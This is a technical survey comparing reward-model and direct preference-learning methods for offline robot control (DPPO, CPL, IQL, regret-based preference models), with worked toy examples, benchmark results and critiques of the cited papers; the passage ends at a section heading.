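# Learning policies directly from preferences without a reward model: contrastive, information-matching and Q-function methods compared

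## Learning from preferences, with and without a reward model

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a machine to act by asking people which of two pieces of behaviour they prefer. It is a branch of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to maximise the reward it gets from a reward function, a formula that scores each action. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a good reward function. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. It is unclear what the reward should be at each moment, but a person who watches two attempts can pick the better one.

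The usual method of learning from such judgements has two stages. First, a neural network called the reward model learns to predict the judgements by assigning a number to each moment of behaviour. Then a standard reinforcement learning algorithm searches for behaviour that receives high numbers. Since 2023, several research groups have published direct methods, which fit behaviour to the judgements without a reward model. An example small enough to work out by hand introduces most of the vocabulary needed to compare the two approaches.

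### Rewards, values and advantages

A *state* describes the situation at one moment (for a walking robot, the angles and speeds of its joints), and an *action* is what the robot does next. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. After every action, the environment moves to a new state and the reward function gives a number, the reward. The *return* is the sum of rewards from now on, with later ones discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first reward counts in full, the second is multiplied by 0.9, the third by 0.81, and so on.

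Suppose a toy robot makes two moves and then stops. If it steps first, it earns a reward of 2 and stays balanced, so its second move earns another 2. If it lunges first, it earns 3 but leans so badly that its second move earns 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, stepping first gives a return of 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8, while lunging first gives a return of 3.

These two numbers are values of the *Q-function*, the expected return after taking a given action in a state and then following a given policy. The *value function* V averages Q over the policy's choices, so a policy that picks each of the two openings half the time has V = 3.4. The *advantage* of an action is Q minus V, which under this policy is +0.4 for the step and −0.4 for the lunge. Under the best policy, which always steps, V is 3.8 and the lunge has an advantage of −0.8.

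So the lunge has the higher reward and the lower Q. A reward model estimates reward, but a good policy has to act on Q. The only purpose of the second stage is to derive Q from the estimated reward.

### How comparisons become a reward model

The people who supply preferences watch *segments*, short stretches of behaviour that a computer has stored as sequences of states and actions. For each pair they pick one segment or, in some datasets, declare a tie. To get from these picks to rewards, one needs an assumption about how people choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, write for two segments σ¹ and σ⁰ as

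$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0)=\frac{\exp\sum_t r(s^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t r(s^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t r(s^0_t,a^0_t)}.$$

The model adds up the rewards in each segment without discounting, takes the difference between the two sums, and applies the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In the toy example, the two steps add up to 4 and the lunge with its failed second move adds up to 3, so the model predicts that a person prefers the steps with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73.

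Training runs this backwards. The rewards are unknown, a network guesses them, and the cross-entropy loss measures how badly the guesses predict the labels:

$$L=-\big[\,y\log P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^0)+(1-y)\log P(\sigma^0\succ\sigma^1)\,\big],$$

where y is 1 if the person chose σ¹, 0 if they chose σ⁰, and 0.5 for a tie. If the person does choose the steps, the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31. If they choose the lunge it is 1.31, and gradient descent shifts the guessed rewards in the lunge's favour. Nobody ever tells the network what a single moment is worth. It has to work that out from which segments win.

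The assumption that people judge a segment by the sum of its rewards, with every moment counting equally, is open to doubt. Someone watching a robot may judge the entire clip by the moment it nearly fell. In *RoDiF*, Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026) raise another objection, taken from earlier work. If the only reward is for reaching a goal, two segments that both fall short have the same sum, even if one robot walked towards the goal and the other walked away. They therefore replace rewards with advantages in the formula, an idea related to the regret model of preference that CPL, one of the direct methods, builds on.

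Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, kept the reward model but loosened the assumption. Their network uses a transformer, the architecture behind language models, to read the whole segment, so the reward at each step can depend on everything that happened up to that step. A further layer uses the complete segment to give each step a weight, and the Bradley-Terry formula is applied to the weighted sum of rewards. To score new data, the network reads the most recent 100 steps and outputs the reward for the latest one. Preference Transformer (PT) followed by IQL, an offline algorithm, became the standard two-stage baseline for direct methods.

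### A constant that the comparisons leave open

Because only the difference between the sums matters, comparisons cannot settle where zero lies on the reward scale. Add 10 to every reward in the toy example. The steps now total 24 and the lunge 23. The difference is still 1 and the probability still 0.73. For any two segments of H steps each,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}(r^1_t+c)-\sum_{t=1}^{H}(r^0_t+c)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}r^1_t-\sum_{t=1}^{H}r^0_t+(Hc-Hc),$$

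and the constant c drops out. (With unequal lengths it would not: a multiple of c would survive.) Every c gives the same loss, so the value that training ends up with owes nothing to the labels.

The Q-function does depend on c. Adding 10 to every reward raises Q for the step from 3.8 to 12 + 0.9 × 12 = 22.8, and Q for the lunge from 3 to 13 + 0.9 × 10 = 22. The gap between them is still 0.8, so the advantages and the best policy do not change.

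Shifting every reward by a constant can change the best plan when an episode can end early. Suppose the lunge now ends in a fall that stops the episode, and we subtract 10 from every reward instead. The lunge returns −7, while the two steps return −8 + 0.9 × (−8) = −15.2. Falling immediately is now the best plan, even though the shifted reward function fits every comparison of equal-length segments as well as the original. This matters for simulated walking robots, whose hand-written reward includes a bonus for staying upright that a poorly chosen constant could cancel.

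Two-stage methods deal with this by adjusting the learned rewards before the second stage. Kim and colleagues, for example, rescale them by the gap between the best and worst returns in the dataset. The direct methods DPPO, CPL and IPL each have some version of the same freedom, and each needs an extra term or coefficient to remove it.

### The second stage, on fixed data

Once the reward model is trained, it assigns a reward to every step of a much larger set of unlabelled recordings, and a reinforcement learning algorithm learns a policy from the recordings and their rewards. Most of the research compared here uses *offline data*, a fixed set of recorded behaviour, so the robot never tries anything out during training. The *behaviour policy* is whatever produced the recordings, which can be a partly trained network or a person with a controller.

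Offline learning has a particular trap. Ordinary Q-learning moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards

$$r(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

the reward now plus the discounted value (γ is the discount factor) of the best action in the next state s′. The maximum runs over all actions, including ones that nobody recorded. Suppose the recordings show the balanced toy robot taking only ordinary steps, worth 2. The Q-network will still output a number for a somersault, and that number is a guess. If the guess happens to be 6, the maximum picks it, and the opening step gets a Q of 2 + 0.9 × 6 = 7.4 when the truth is 3.8. A robot with access to the environment would attempt the somersault, land on its head, and bring the estimate down. Offline, nothing corrects it. Worse, the maximum seeks out whichever guesses err on the high side.

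*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduces IQL, an algorithm that avoids this problem by never evaluating actions that are not in the dataset. IQL alternates between two updates and then extracts a policy.

The first update fits V(s) to the Q-values of the recorded actions with a lopsided squared error:

$$L_V=\big|\tau-\mathbf{1}(u<0)\big|\,u^2,\qquad u=Q(s,a)-V(s).$$

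With τ above 0.5, the loss weights an error more heavily when V lies below a recorded action's value than when it lies above. If the toy recordings contain steps and lunges in equal numbers, τ = 0.5 gives the average of 3.4, τ = 0.7 gives 3.56 and τ = 0.9 gives 3.72. As τ approaches 1, V approaches 3.8, the value of the best action in the recordings.

The second update moves Q(s, a) towards r(s, a) + γV(s′) with an ordinary squared error. Without a separate V, the lopsided error would also make an action look good if it once led to a good state by chance.

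Finally, the policy learns to imitate the recorded actions, each weighted by exp(β(Q − V)). With a small β the policy comes close to copying the data, and as β grows it concentrates on the best recorded actions. An and colleagues list τ = 0.7 and β = 3 for their locomotion runs. At those settings, a recorded step in the toy example would get about eleven times the weight of a recorded lunge.

The teaching text *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that offline learning can improve a policy without maximising over actions that the data do not support. But IQL only guards against unfounded Q-values for those actions. If the reward labels are wrong, IQL will still optimise for them.

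### Why drop the reward model?

Hejna and Sadigh stress that a two-stage method can end up training four networks separately: the reward model, two networks that estimate Q, and the policy. Errors in the reward model pass into Q and then into the policy, which Hejna and Sadigh blame for results that vary a lot between training runs. They add that a learned reward is only as good as its coverage of states and actions, and that comparisons are expensive to collect.

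An and colleagues illustrate the problem by plotting a learned reward against the true reward for a simulated hopping robot. The two match poorly, but I would not rely too heavily on that plot.

If the reward model was trained on human labels, part of the mismatch may arise because the model correctly learned its labellers' preferences, which often differ from hand-written rewards. Kim and colleagues compared their human labels with those of a "scripted teacher", a program that always picks the segment with the higher true reward, and found high disagreement on every task.

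The need for tuning is a more mundane complaint about reward models, and probably a more solid one. A reward model has its own architecture, learning rate, batch size and stopping point to choose. Choosing the stopping point properly takes a held-out set of comparisons, which uses up labels that could have gone into training, so many researchers stop at some accuracy threshold instead. The second stage, reinforcement learning on the learned reward, is also sensitive to implementation choices. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) varied the implementation of IQL and found five changes that each cut its total return by 14 to 17 percent. The largest drop came from leaving out reward normalisation, which is awkward to apply to a learned reward because its zero is arbitrary.

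In *Beyond Reward*, Kang, Shi and colleagues (2023) object to the reward itself because they see a single number per step as an "information bottleneck" between what the person meant and what the policy learns, especially in tasks where the right judgement depends on history. They also worry that a policy trained in isolation will find and exploit loopholes in a miscalibrated reward. They take the bottleneck as an assumption from earlier work. PT partly addresses it by letting the reward depend on the past, but Hejna and Sadigh point out that IQL assumes the reward depends only on the current state and action, so the two stages contradict each other.

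### The test beds

Most of the experiments use recordings from *D4RL* (2020), a benchmark suite for offline reinforcement learning. In its locomotion tasks, simulated robots (a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a flat "half-cheetah") must move forward without falling. The two relevant kinds of recording are *medium-replay*, which contains what a partly trained policy did while it was still learning, and *medium-expert*, which mixes expert and mediocre behaviour in equal parts.

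D4RL also has harder tasks. In Adroit pen, a robotic hand with 24 degrees of freedom manipulates a pen. In Kitchen, a robot arm has to open a microwave, move a kettle, switch on a light and open a cabinet, in that order. An and colleagues left out D4RL's popular AntMaze navigation task because of a bug. The goal changes from episode to episode in the recorded data but is always the same in the environment.

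Two further benchmarks cover robot arms. Robomimic supplies recordings of people steering an arm to lift a cube or put a can in a bin, made by either one skilled operator or six of mixed ability. MetaWorld has tasks such as pressing a button or opening a drawer, for which Hejna and Sadigh used scripted labels in sets of 500 to 4,000 comparisons. These benchmarks are old for the field, but people still maintain them. *Minari* (2026), a public library, hosts 31 datasets from D4RL and 50 from MetaWorld.

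The human labels come mostly from Kim and colleagues, who did the labelling themselves. They watched pairs of three-second clips (100 steps each) drawn at random from the recordings. They labelled 500 pairs for each medium-replay locomotion dataset, 100 for each medium-expert one, and 100 or 500 for the Robomimic tasks. Their instructions for the hopper were to prefer the robot that moved further to the right using little energy, but to mark down an unsteady landing even if that robot had travelled further. An and colleagues followed the same protocol to label half-cheetah and Kitchen. They credit their pen labels to Kim and colleagues too, but Kim and colleagues' paper lists no pen task.

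These datasets are tiny, and the labellers were robotics researchers who knew what the tasks were for. The methods learn from human preferences, but for D4RL, researchers report the return under the original hand-written reward, which measures something slightly different. They scale this return so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

### What the direct methods train instead

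The direct methods fall into three families. Contrastive methods train the policy itself, with a loss that moves it closer to the segment a person preferred and further from the other. DPPO, from An and colleagues, measures closeness by the distance between the policy's actions and the recorded ones. It also trains a separate network to predict which segment a person would choose, but that network assigns no rewards. CPL (Contrastive Preference Learning) instead uses the probabilities that the policy gives to the recorded actions, much as DPO does for language models. The information-matching method OPPO, from Kang and colleagues, trains an encoder that compresses a recorded trajectory into a context vector z, a policy that reproduces behaviour from such a vector, and one vector that represents what people like best. IPL, from Hejna and Sadigh, trains a Q-function and calculates the reward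 it implies, which is Q(s, a) minus the discounted value of the next state. For the toy robot's opening step that is 3.8 − 0.9 × 2 = 2, the original reward. IPL adjusts Q until these implicit rewards predict the labels. It therefore still has one number per step, so if Kang and colleagues are right about the bottleneck, removing the reward network does not remove it.

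## Contrastive learning on action distances: DPPO

DPPO (Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization) takes its loss function from contrastive learning, a technique that computer vision researchers use to train networks on unlabelled images. Each training example starts from an *anchor*, say a photograph of a dog. An altered copy of the same photograph, cropped or recoloured, is the *positive*, and other photographs are the *negatives*. An encoder f turns every picture into a vector, and training minimises

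$$-\log\frac{\exp\big(f(x)^\top f(x^+)\big)}{\exp\big(f(x)^\top f(x^+)\big)+\sum_i\exp\big(f(x)^\top f(x_i^-)\big)},$$

where x is the anchor, x⁺ the positive and each x⁻ a negative. The dot product of two vectors measures how similar they are. With a single negative, a similarity of 2 to the positive and 0 to the negative gives a loss of 0.13. Swap the two similarities and the loss is 2.13.

An and colleagues use the policy as the anchor, the segment a person preferred as the positive, and the other segment as the negative. The method needs no encoder because it directly measures how far a policy is from a segment.

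### From distances to a score

A robot's action is a list of numbers, roughly one per motor, so the gap between two actions is an ordinary Euclidean distance. At every state in a segment, DPPO compares the action that the policy would take with the action in the recording, and then averages over the segment:

$$d(\pi,\sigma)=\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{t=0}^{k}\mathbb{E}_{\tilde a\sim\pi(\cdot|s_t)}\big[\lVert\tilde a-a_t\rVert_2\big].$$

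Suppose a one-motor robot's recorded commands were 0.2 and 0.4, and the policy would have sent 0.3 and 0.7. The distances are then 0.1 and 0.3, and their mean is 0.2. The expectation covers policies that choose at random among several actions. In the robot experiments, An and colleagues used a policy with one fixed action per state, after finding that this did not affect performance.

Write d⁰ for the distance to the preferred segment and d¹ for the distance to the rejected one. The score, which training maximises, is

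$$s=\log\frac{\exp(-d^0)}{\exp(-d^0)+\exp(-d^1)}=-\log\big(1+e^{\,d^0-d^1}\big).$$

This is the logarithm of a Bradley-Terry probability with minus the distance where the summed reward used to be. The second form comes from dividing top and bottom by exp(−d⁰), and it makes the behaviour at the extremes easy to read. When d⁰ is much larger than d¹, the 1 hardly matters and the score is about −(d⁰ − d¹). When d⁰ is much smaller, the exponential vanishes and the score is about 0. Together,

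$$s\approx-\max\{0,\;d^0-d^1\}.$$

The paper prints this approximation without the minus sign, which cannot be right, since the logarithm of a probability is never positive.

The score is flawed because it depends only on the gap between the two distances. A policy at distances (1, 2) and a policy at distances (4, 5) both score −log(1 + e⁻¹) = −0.313. A learned reward similarly leaves a constant undetermined, but the ambiguity does more harm here because adding 3 to both distances describes a different policy, one farther from all the recorded behavior.

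An and colleagues repair the flaw with a weight λ, between 0 and 1, on the distance to the rejected segment:

$$s_\lambda=-\log\big(1+e^{\,d^0-\lambda d^1}\big).$$

With λ = 0.5, distances of (1, 2) give an exponent of 1 − 1 = 0 and a score of −0.693. Distances of (4, 5) give an exponent of 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 and a score of −1.701. In general, moving α further from both segments raises the exponent by (1 − λ)α, so the policy now pays for drifting. (CPL later reuses λ with action probabilities in place of distances.)

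The weight λ also determines how much DPPO resembles plain imitation. Differentiating the score shows that the push away from the rejected segment is λ times as strong as the pull towards the preferred one. If the policy is equally far from all segments, a segment that wins a share p of its comparisons attracts the policy on balance when p > λ(1 − p), or equivalently p > λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 0.5, the value for the locomotion tasks, every segment that wins more than a third of its comparisons attracts the policy. An and colleagues set λ to 0.1 for the pen and Kitchen tasks, which lowers the threshold to one in eleven. At that setting, DPPO imitates nearly everything in the recordings but gives more weight to the better segments.

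### The preference predictor

There are few labelled pairs, so instead of maximising the score on them directly, DPPO uses them to train a preference predictor. It then draws pairs of segments from the large unlabelled dataset, uses the predictor to label the preferred segment in each pair, and trains the policy on those labels.

DPPO learns "without reward modeling," but it still trains two networks in two stages, first the predictor and then the policy. An and colleagues' released code has a separate command for each. The predictor is a modified Preference Transformer that outputs a vector per step instead of a reward, pools the vectors, and feeds the result to a final layer that produces a preference score. Like a reward model, it needs its own tuning. DPPO does remove the reinforcement learning. It has no Q-function or discounting, and the policy trains by supervised learning on the predictor's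 labels.

This predictor differs little from a reward model. In a small language-model test, An and colleagues used the predictor's output as the reward for their PPO baseline.

The formula for labelling new pairs contains another slip. An and colleagues define label 0 to mean that σ⁰ won, but the printed rule assigns label 1 when the predictor favours σ⁰. Implementing the rule as printed would train the policy to imitate the less preferred segment in each pair.

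With so few labels, a transformer can fit them in erratic ways. An and colleagues slid a window along one recording and asked the predictor to compare each segment with the one starting a single step later. The two share almost all of their content, but the predicted preference swung widely from one window to the next. They therefore added a second term to the predictor's loss:

$$\ell=\text{cross-entropy on labelled pairs}+\nu\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat P[\sigma\succ\sigma']-0.5)^2\big].$$

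Here σ′ comes from the same recording as σ, shifted by a random number of steps with a standard deviation of 20, and ν = 1. The penalty pulls the prediction for such overlapping pairs towards a tie.

They reason that a person could hardly tell the two clips apart. That is convincing for a shift of one step but less so for a shift of 20 steps, which is 0.6 seconds of a three-second clip. If the robot falls in the last half second of one clip and the other ends just before the fall, a person would notice the difference.

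### Results on the pen and in the kitchen

DPPO beat PT with IQL on average in locomotion, but its most striking scores came from Adroit pen, which uses a 24-joint robotic hand. The table gives An and colleagues' means and standard deviations over five training runs. "Top 10%" means plain imitation of the 10% of recordings that PT's learned reward ranked highest.

| Method | pen-human | pen-cloned | Pen average | kitchen-mixed | kitchen-partial | Kitchen average |
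|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPPO | 76.3 ± 14.4 | 75.1 ± 7.7 | 75.7 | 52.5 ± 3.1 | 49.4 ± 5.7 | 51.0 |
| PT + IQL | 53.0 ± 31.7 | 42.9 ± 24.4 | 48.0 | 48.0 ± 11.9 | 40.2 ± 12.3 | 44.1 |
| PT + IQL, smoothness penalty added | 53.7 ± 42.3 | 49.8 ± 32.2 | 51.8 | 49.4 ± 5.2 | 49.4 ± 5.2 | 49.4 |
| PT + imitation of top 10% | 19.4 ± 6.7 | 37.4 ± 7.5 | 28.4 | 40.9 ± 9.0 | 53.4 ± 9.0 | 47.2 |
| IQL with true rewards | 53.8 ± 36.9 | 51.3 ± 37.1 | 52.6 | 50.6 ± 6.2 | 58.8 ± 6.5 | 54.7 |

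On the pen tasks, DPPO scored 28 points more than the two-stage baseline. It also scored 23 more than IQL with the true rewards, even though DPPO was trained only on comparisons. Its runs also varied much less. With five runs per method, the lead on pen-cloned is fairly secure, but the lead on pen-human is only about one and a half times its standard error.

The Kitchen result is much weaker. DPPO led PT with IQL by 7 points, but adding only the smoothness penalty to PT's reward model closed 5 points of that gap. The table has the same entry for that variant on both Kitchen datasets, so one may be a copying error. An and colleagues write that DPPO outperforms the imitation baselines on all tasks, but in their table, imitation of the top 10% scores 53.4 on kitchen-partial and DPPO scores 49.4. IQL with true rewards also beat DPPO on that dataset.

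An and colleagues ran their ablations on one locomotion dataset, hopper-medium-replay, with λ at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and ν at 0, 0.5, 1 and 2. Performance suffered without the λ repair (λ = 1) or without the smoothness penalty (ν = 0), but otherwise depended little on the exact values. The λ of 0.1 used for the pen and Kitchen scores is outside the tested range, and the paper does not explain the choice.

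An and colleagues also varied the number of labels, from 100 to 500 on hopper-medium-replay and from 10 to 100 on hopper-medium-expert. DPPO outperformed PT with IQL at every number of labels. With 200 labels on medium-replay, the robot trained with PT learned to stand still. DPPO still had the best averages when they replaced the human labels with scripted ones.

Other groups have had mixed results with DPPO. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests it on MetaWorld's robot arm. With 500 labels, DPPO succeeded in 41 percent of attempts on one task, where none of the other five baselines passed 16 percent. On another task it came last with 12 percent, while PT reached 57 percent. Doubling the labels changed DPPO's scores on these tasks by no more than two points, which suggests that a shortage of labels did not limit its performance.

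### Do high-dimensional actions explain the pen result?

An and colleagues conjecture that learning a Q-function becomes too hard when actions have 24 dimensions, as they do in the pen task. Actions for their other robots have between 3 and 9. If they are right, other methods that learn a Q-function should also struggle with the pen task, however good their rewards are.

Other researchers' results contradict this. In *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) tuned IQL on four training runs and measured it on ten new ones. With true rewards, it scored 81.5 on pen-human and 77.2 on pen-cloned, slightly more than DPPO. Their own algorithm, ReBRAC, which also learns a Q-function, scored 103.5 and 91.8. CQL, an offline algorithm that lowers the Q-values of unrecorded actions, averaged only 43.3 in An and colleagues' runs with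 true rewards, but *Exclusively Penalized Q-learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports 82.0 and 90.7 for a revised version.

Overfitting is a better explanation. *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning (2022)* describes the "human" dataset as demonstrations by a person, and the "cloned" one as an equal mix of these and data from a policy that imitates them. A policy network can easily memorise such narrow data. *The Role of Deep Learning Regularizations on Actors in Offline RL (2024)* regularises IQL's policy network to reduce overfitting. With the hand's dimensions unchanged, an L1 penalty, which keeps the network's weights small, raised IQL's score from 20.4 to 107.4 on pen-human and from 5.3 to 90.4 on pen-cloned. Not every regulariser worked, and one combination of three scored 0.6 on pen-cloned.

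An and colleagues trained DPPO's policy with a dropout rate of 0.25, and IQL with its default rate of 0.1. Dropout is a regulariser that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. They report no run with equal rates, so how much of the gap comes from dropout is unknown. Plain copying of the data scored 34.4 and 56.9 in Tarasov and colleagues' table, so imitation alone does not explain the gap.

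Papers also report very different scores for IQL with true rewards on pen-human (20.4, 53.8 and 81.5). That range is nearly three times DPPO's lead on the same dataset. DPPO may still be the better way to learn from comparisons on this task, because all the strong Q-learning scores used the true reward. Finding out would require comparing it with a well-tuned IQL that uses a learned reward.

### What the score leaves out

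An and colleagues acknowledge that DPPO does not model mistakes in the human labels and ignores how confident the predictor is. A pair with a predicted preference of 0.51 trains the policy as strongly as a pair at 0.99. Near-ties must be common when a program draws pairs at random, and their labels are nearly random.

DPPO also cannot identify which steps made a segment preferable. *PAWS*, by Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), describes this as a problem for the whole field, because many ways of dividing credit among the steps fit the same label. They attribute the problem to methods that train a network on whole segments and then query it on single steps. DPPO avoids that mismatch because its predictor only evaluates whole segments, but the policy still moves towards every action in the preferred segment, including a stumble from which the robot recovered. PAWS does not separate good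 steps from bad ones within a segment either, but it weights each segment by its estimated advantage, so a clear winner counts for more than a marginal one.

A deeper limitation is that An and colleagues assume, without deriving it, that a good policy lies closer to the preferred segment. They do not show that the policy with the highest score is optimal under any model of human preferences. Euclidean distance between motor commands is also a rough measure of similarity, because a tiny error at the wrong moment can topple a hopper, while a large one at another moment may be harmless.

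DPPO can learn the wrong move in the toy robot example if segments are too short. Suppose each segment contains a single move, and people prefer the move with the higher reward. They pick the lunge (3) over the step (2), so DPPO learns to lunge. A two-stage method would also learn to prefer the lunge from these comparisons, but it would learn from comparisons of second moves that the balanced robot earns 2 more than the leaning one. Its Q-function would combine the two and choose the step. DPPO has no Q-function to do this, so it relies on segments long enough to show the consequences of a move. A hundred-step segment will usually include a hopper's fall, but it may not cover a long task like Kitchen.

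## Contrastive learning on action probabilities: CPL

DPPO failed in the one-move example because the labellers considered only the immediate reward of each move. A labeller who saw that the lunge ruins the next move would have picked the step, and DPPO would have learned to step. CPL (Contrastive Preference Learning) assumes that people take such later effects into account. If they do, their labels already reflect the long-term consequences that a Q-function would estimate, and supervised learning on the labels can find a good policy.

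### Reward and regret

The usual Bradley-Terry formula scores a segment by the sum of its rewards. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) propose scoring the segment by its *regret* instead, the value it loses compared with optimal behaviour.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every move until it reaches a goal five moves away. In one recording it makes two moves towards the goal, and in another it makes two moves away. Both segments miss the goal and both sum to −2, so the usual formula predicts that people choose between them at random. Regret separates them. When actions have certain outcomes, it is

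$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_0)-\Big(\sum_t r_t+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big),$$

where V* is the value of a state under the best policy. Without discounting, the starting state is worth −5. The robot that approached the goal ends three moves away from it, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The robot that retreated ends seven moves away, and its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Knox and colleagues apply the logistic function to the difference, which gives a 98 percent chance that a person prefers the first robot.

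When chance affects what happens, they add up the shortfall of each action instead:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]=-\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t).$$

The regret formula scores the quality of a decision regardless of luck, so buying a lottery ticket can score badly even if the ticket wins. For the toy robot, the step has an optimal advantage of 0 and the lunge has −0.8. For one-move segments, the regret formula predicts that people pick the step with probability 0.69, while the summed-reward formula predicts 0.27.

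Preference-based methods have to account for the later effects of actions. Two-stage methods do this with the Q-function, DPPO relies on the length of the segments, and CPL relies on the labeller.

Knox and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited comparisons of all possible segments, labels based on regret always determine the set of optimal policies, while labels based on summed reward may not. In one of their counterexamples, a safe action earns 0, and a risky one either wins a prize or loses 10, with equal chances. The risky action is better if the prize exceeds 10. A labeller who ranks outcomes by reward and never makes a mistake will prefer the win to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so these labels cannot be used to tell which action is better. A labeller who judges by regret will prefer both outcomes of the risky action to the safe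 one when the prize is 11, and the safe one to both when the prize is 9.

### Do people judge by regret?

To find out, Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. A van earns 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. Each move subtracts 1 or 2 depending on the road surface, a coin adds 1, and a roadblock subtracts 1. The instructions converted these values into dollars. After playing the game, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. The researchers discarded the data from anyone who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting the sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

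Knox and colleagues knew the true rewards, so they could calculate both the regret and the summed reward of every segment and check which predicted people's choices better. They fitted only a scaling factor for each. On held-out choices, the cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for a coin flip.

Converted to probabilities, these losses mean that the regret formula typically gave a probability of about 0.57 to the answer a person chose, compared with 0.54 for summed reward and 0.50 for a coin flip. Regret predicts better than summed reward, but neither formula predicts individual choices well. Part of the remaining loss is unavoidable, because people could answer "same" and no formula can achieve a loss below 0.69 on a tie.

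A second test supports the same conclusion. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more, with rank correlations of at least 0.3.

The choice of formula made less difference to the policies. With about 180 labels or more, reward functions learned under either formula always led to near-optimal deliveries. With 18 to 90 labels, those learned under the regret formula did so more often than those learned under the summed-reward formula. The researchers had collected a second batch of pairs solely to improve the summed-reward formula's performance. Without that batch, it produced a policy worse than moving at random.

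People may not know what optimal behaviour looks like, and Knox and colleagues accept that their assumption is less plausible when the labeller has less expertise. They designed the game so that bad moves were easy to spot but the best route usually was not, and regret still predicted choices better. However, their subjects had played the game and knew every payoff, whereas someone judging a robotic hand with 24 joints is much less equipped to recognise optimal behaviour.

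*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) raises this objection and instead assumes that a labeller adds up the reward in the segment and then estimates, with some error, how well the policy on screen would continue. Suppose a clip ends with a hopper leaning so badly that this policy would fall, although an expert could recover. A labeller who judges by regret would not mark the clip down for the lean, because the best policy could still recover, but one who extrapolates from the behaviour on screen would. The example of the robot walking towards its goal cannot distinguish between the two labellers, because both would favour that robot.

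### From regret to a loss on the policy

The regret formula contains the optimal advantage A*, which nobody knows. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, get rid of it with a result from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. (Knox is one of their co-authors.) In this branch of the field, the policy earns a bonus for being unpredictable. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)-\alpha\log\pi(a_t|s_t)\big)\Big].$$

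The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so unlikely actions receive a larger bonus. The temperature α scales the bonus.

Consider one state. The best policy there chooses its probabilities to maximise

$$\sum_a\pi(a|s)\big[Q^*(s,a)-\alpha\log\pi(a|s)\big].$$

The solution makes each probability proportional to exp(Q*/α), and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to one:

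$$\pi^*(a|s)=\frac{\exp\big(Q^*(s,a)/\alpha\big)}{\sum_b\exp\big(Q^*(s,b)/\alpha\big)}.$$

The value of the state, including the bonus, turns out to be V*(s) = α log Σ exp(Q*(s, b)/α). The denominator is therefore exp(V*/α), and

$$\pi^*(a|s)=\exp\Big(\frac{Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)}{\alpha}\Big)=\exp\Big(\frac{A^*(s,a)}{\alpha}\Big).$$

Taking logarithms gives the identity that CPL depends on:

$$A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi^*(a|s).$$

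Suppose the robot in the toy example has a choice only at its opening move. The Q-values are 3.8 for the step and 3 for the lunge. With α = 1, V* is log(e³·⁸ + e³) = 4.17, so the advantages are −0.37 and −1.17. Exponentiating them gives the action probabilities, 0.69 and 0.31. The step's advantage is no longer exactly 0, as it is in ordinary reinforcement learning, but the two advantages still differ by 0.8. With α = 0.1, the robot lunges only about once in 3,000 attempts, and the advantages are almost exactly 0 and −0.8. The size of α matters for the human evidence because Knox and colleagues tested ordinary regret, which the maximum-entropy version approaches only when α is small.

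Substituting the identity into the regret formula removes the advantage. The score of a segment becomes a discounted sum of log-probabilities,

$$S^*(\sigma)=\sum_t\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi^*(a_t|s_t),$$

and the probability that a person prefers segment σ⁺ to segment σ⁻ is

$$P(\sigma^+\succ\sigma^-)=\frac{e^{S^*(\sigma^+)}}{e^{S^*(\sigma^+)}+e^{S^*(\sigma^-)}}.$$

The only unknown left is the optimal policy. CPL puts a trainable policy π in its place, which turns S* into a score S that a computer can calculate, and minimises the negative logarithm of the probability over the labelled pairs:

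$$L_{\text{CPL}}=-\log\frac{e^{S(\sigma^+)}}{e^{S(\sigma^+)}+e^{S(\sigma^-)}}.$$

This is ordinary supervised learning. The loss contains no reward, Q-function or value of a next state. (DPO, the best-known direct method for language models, is a special case in which both segments are a single action taken from the same state.)

When α and γ are both 1, the exponential of a segment's summed log-probabilities is the product of its action probabilities. Suppose a policy gives the two actions in the preferred segment probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and the two in the rejected segment 0.3 and 0.2. The products are 0.2 and 0.06. The predicted preference is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.06) = 0.769, and the loss is −log 0.769 = 0.262. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred actions more likely relative to the rejected ones.

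### What the theorems guarantee

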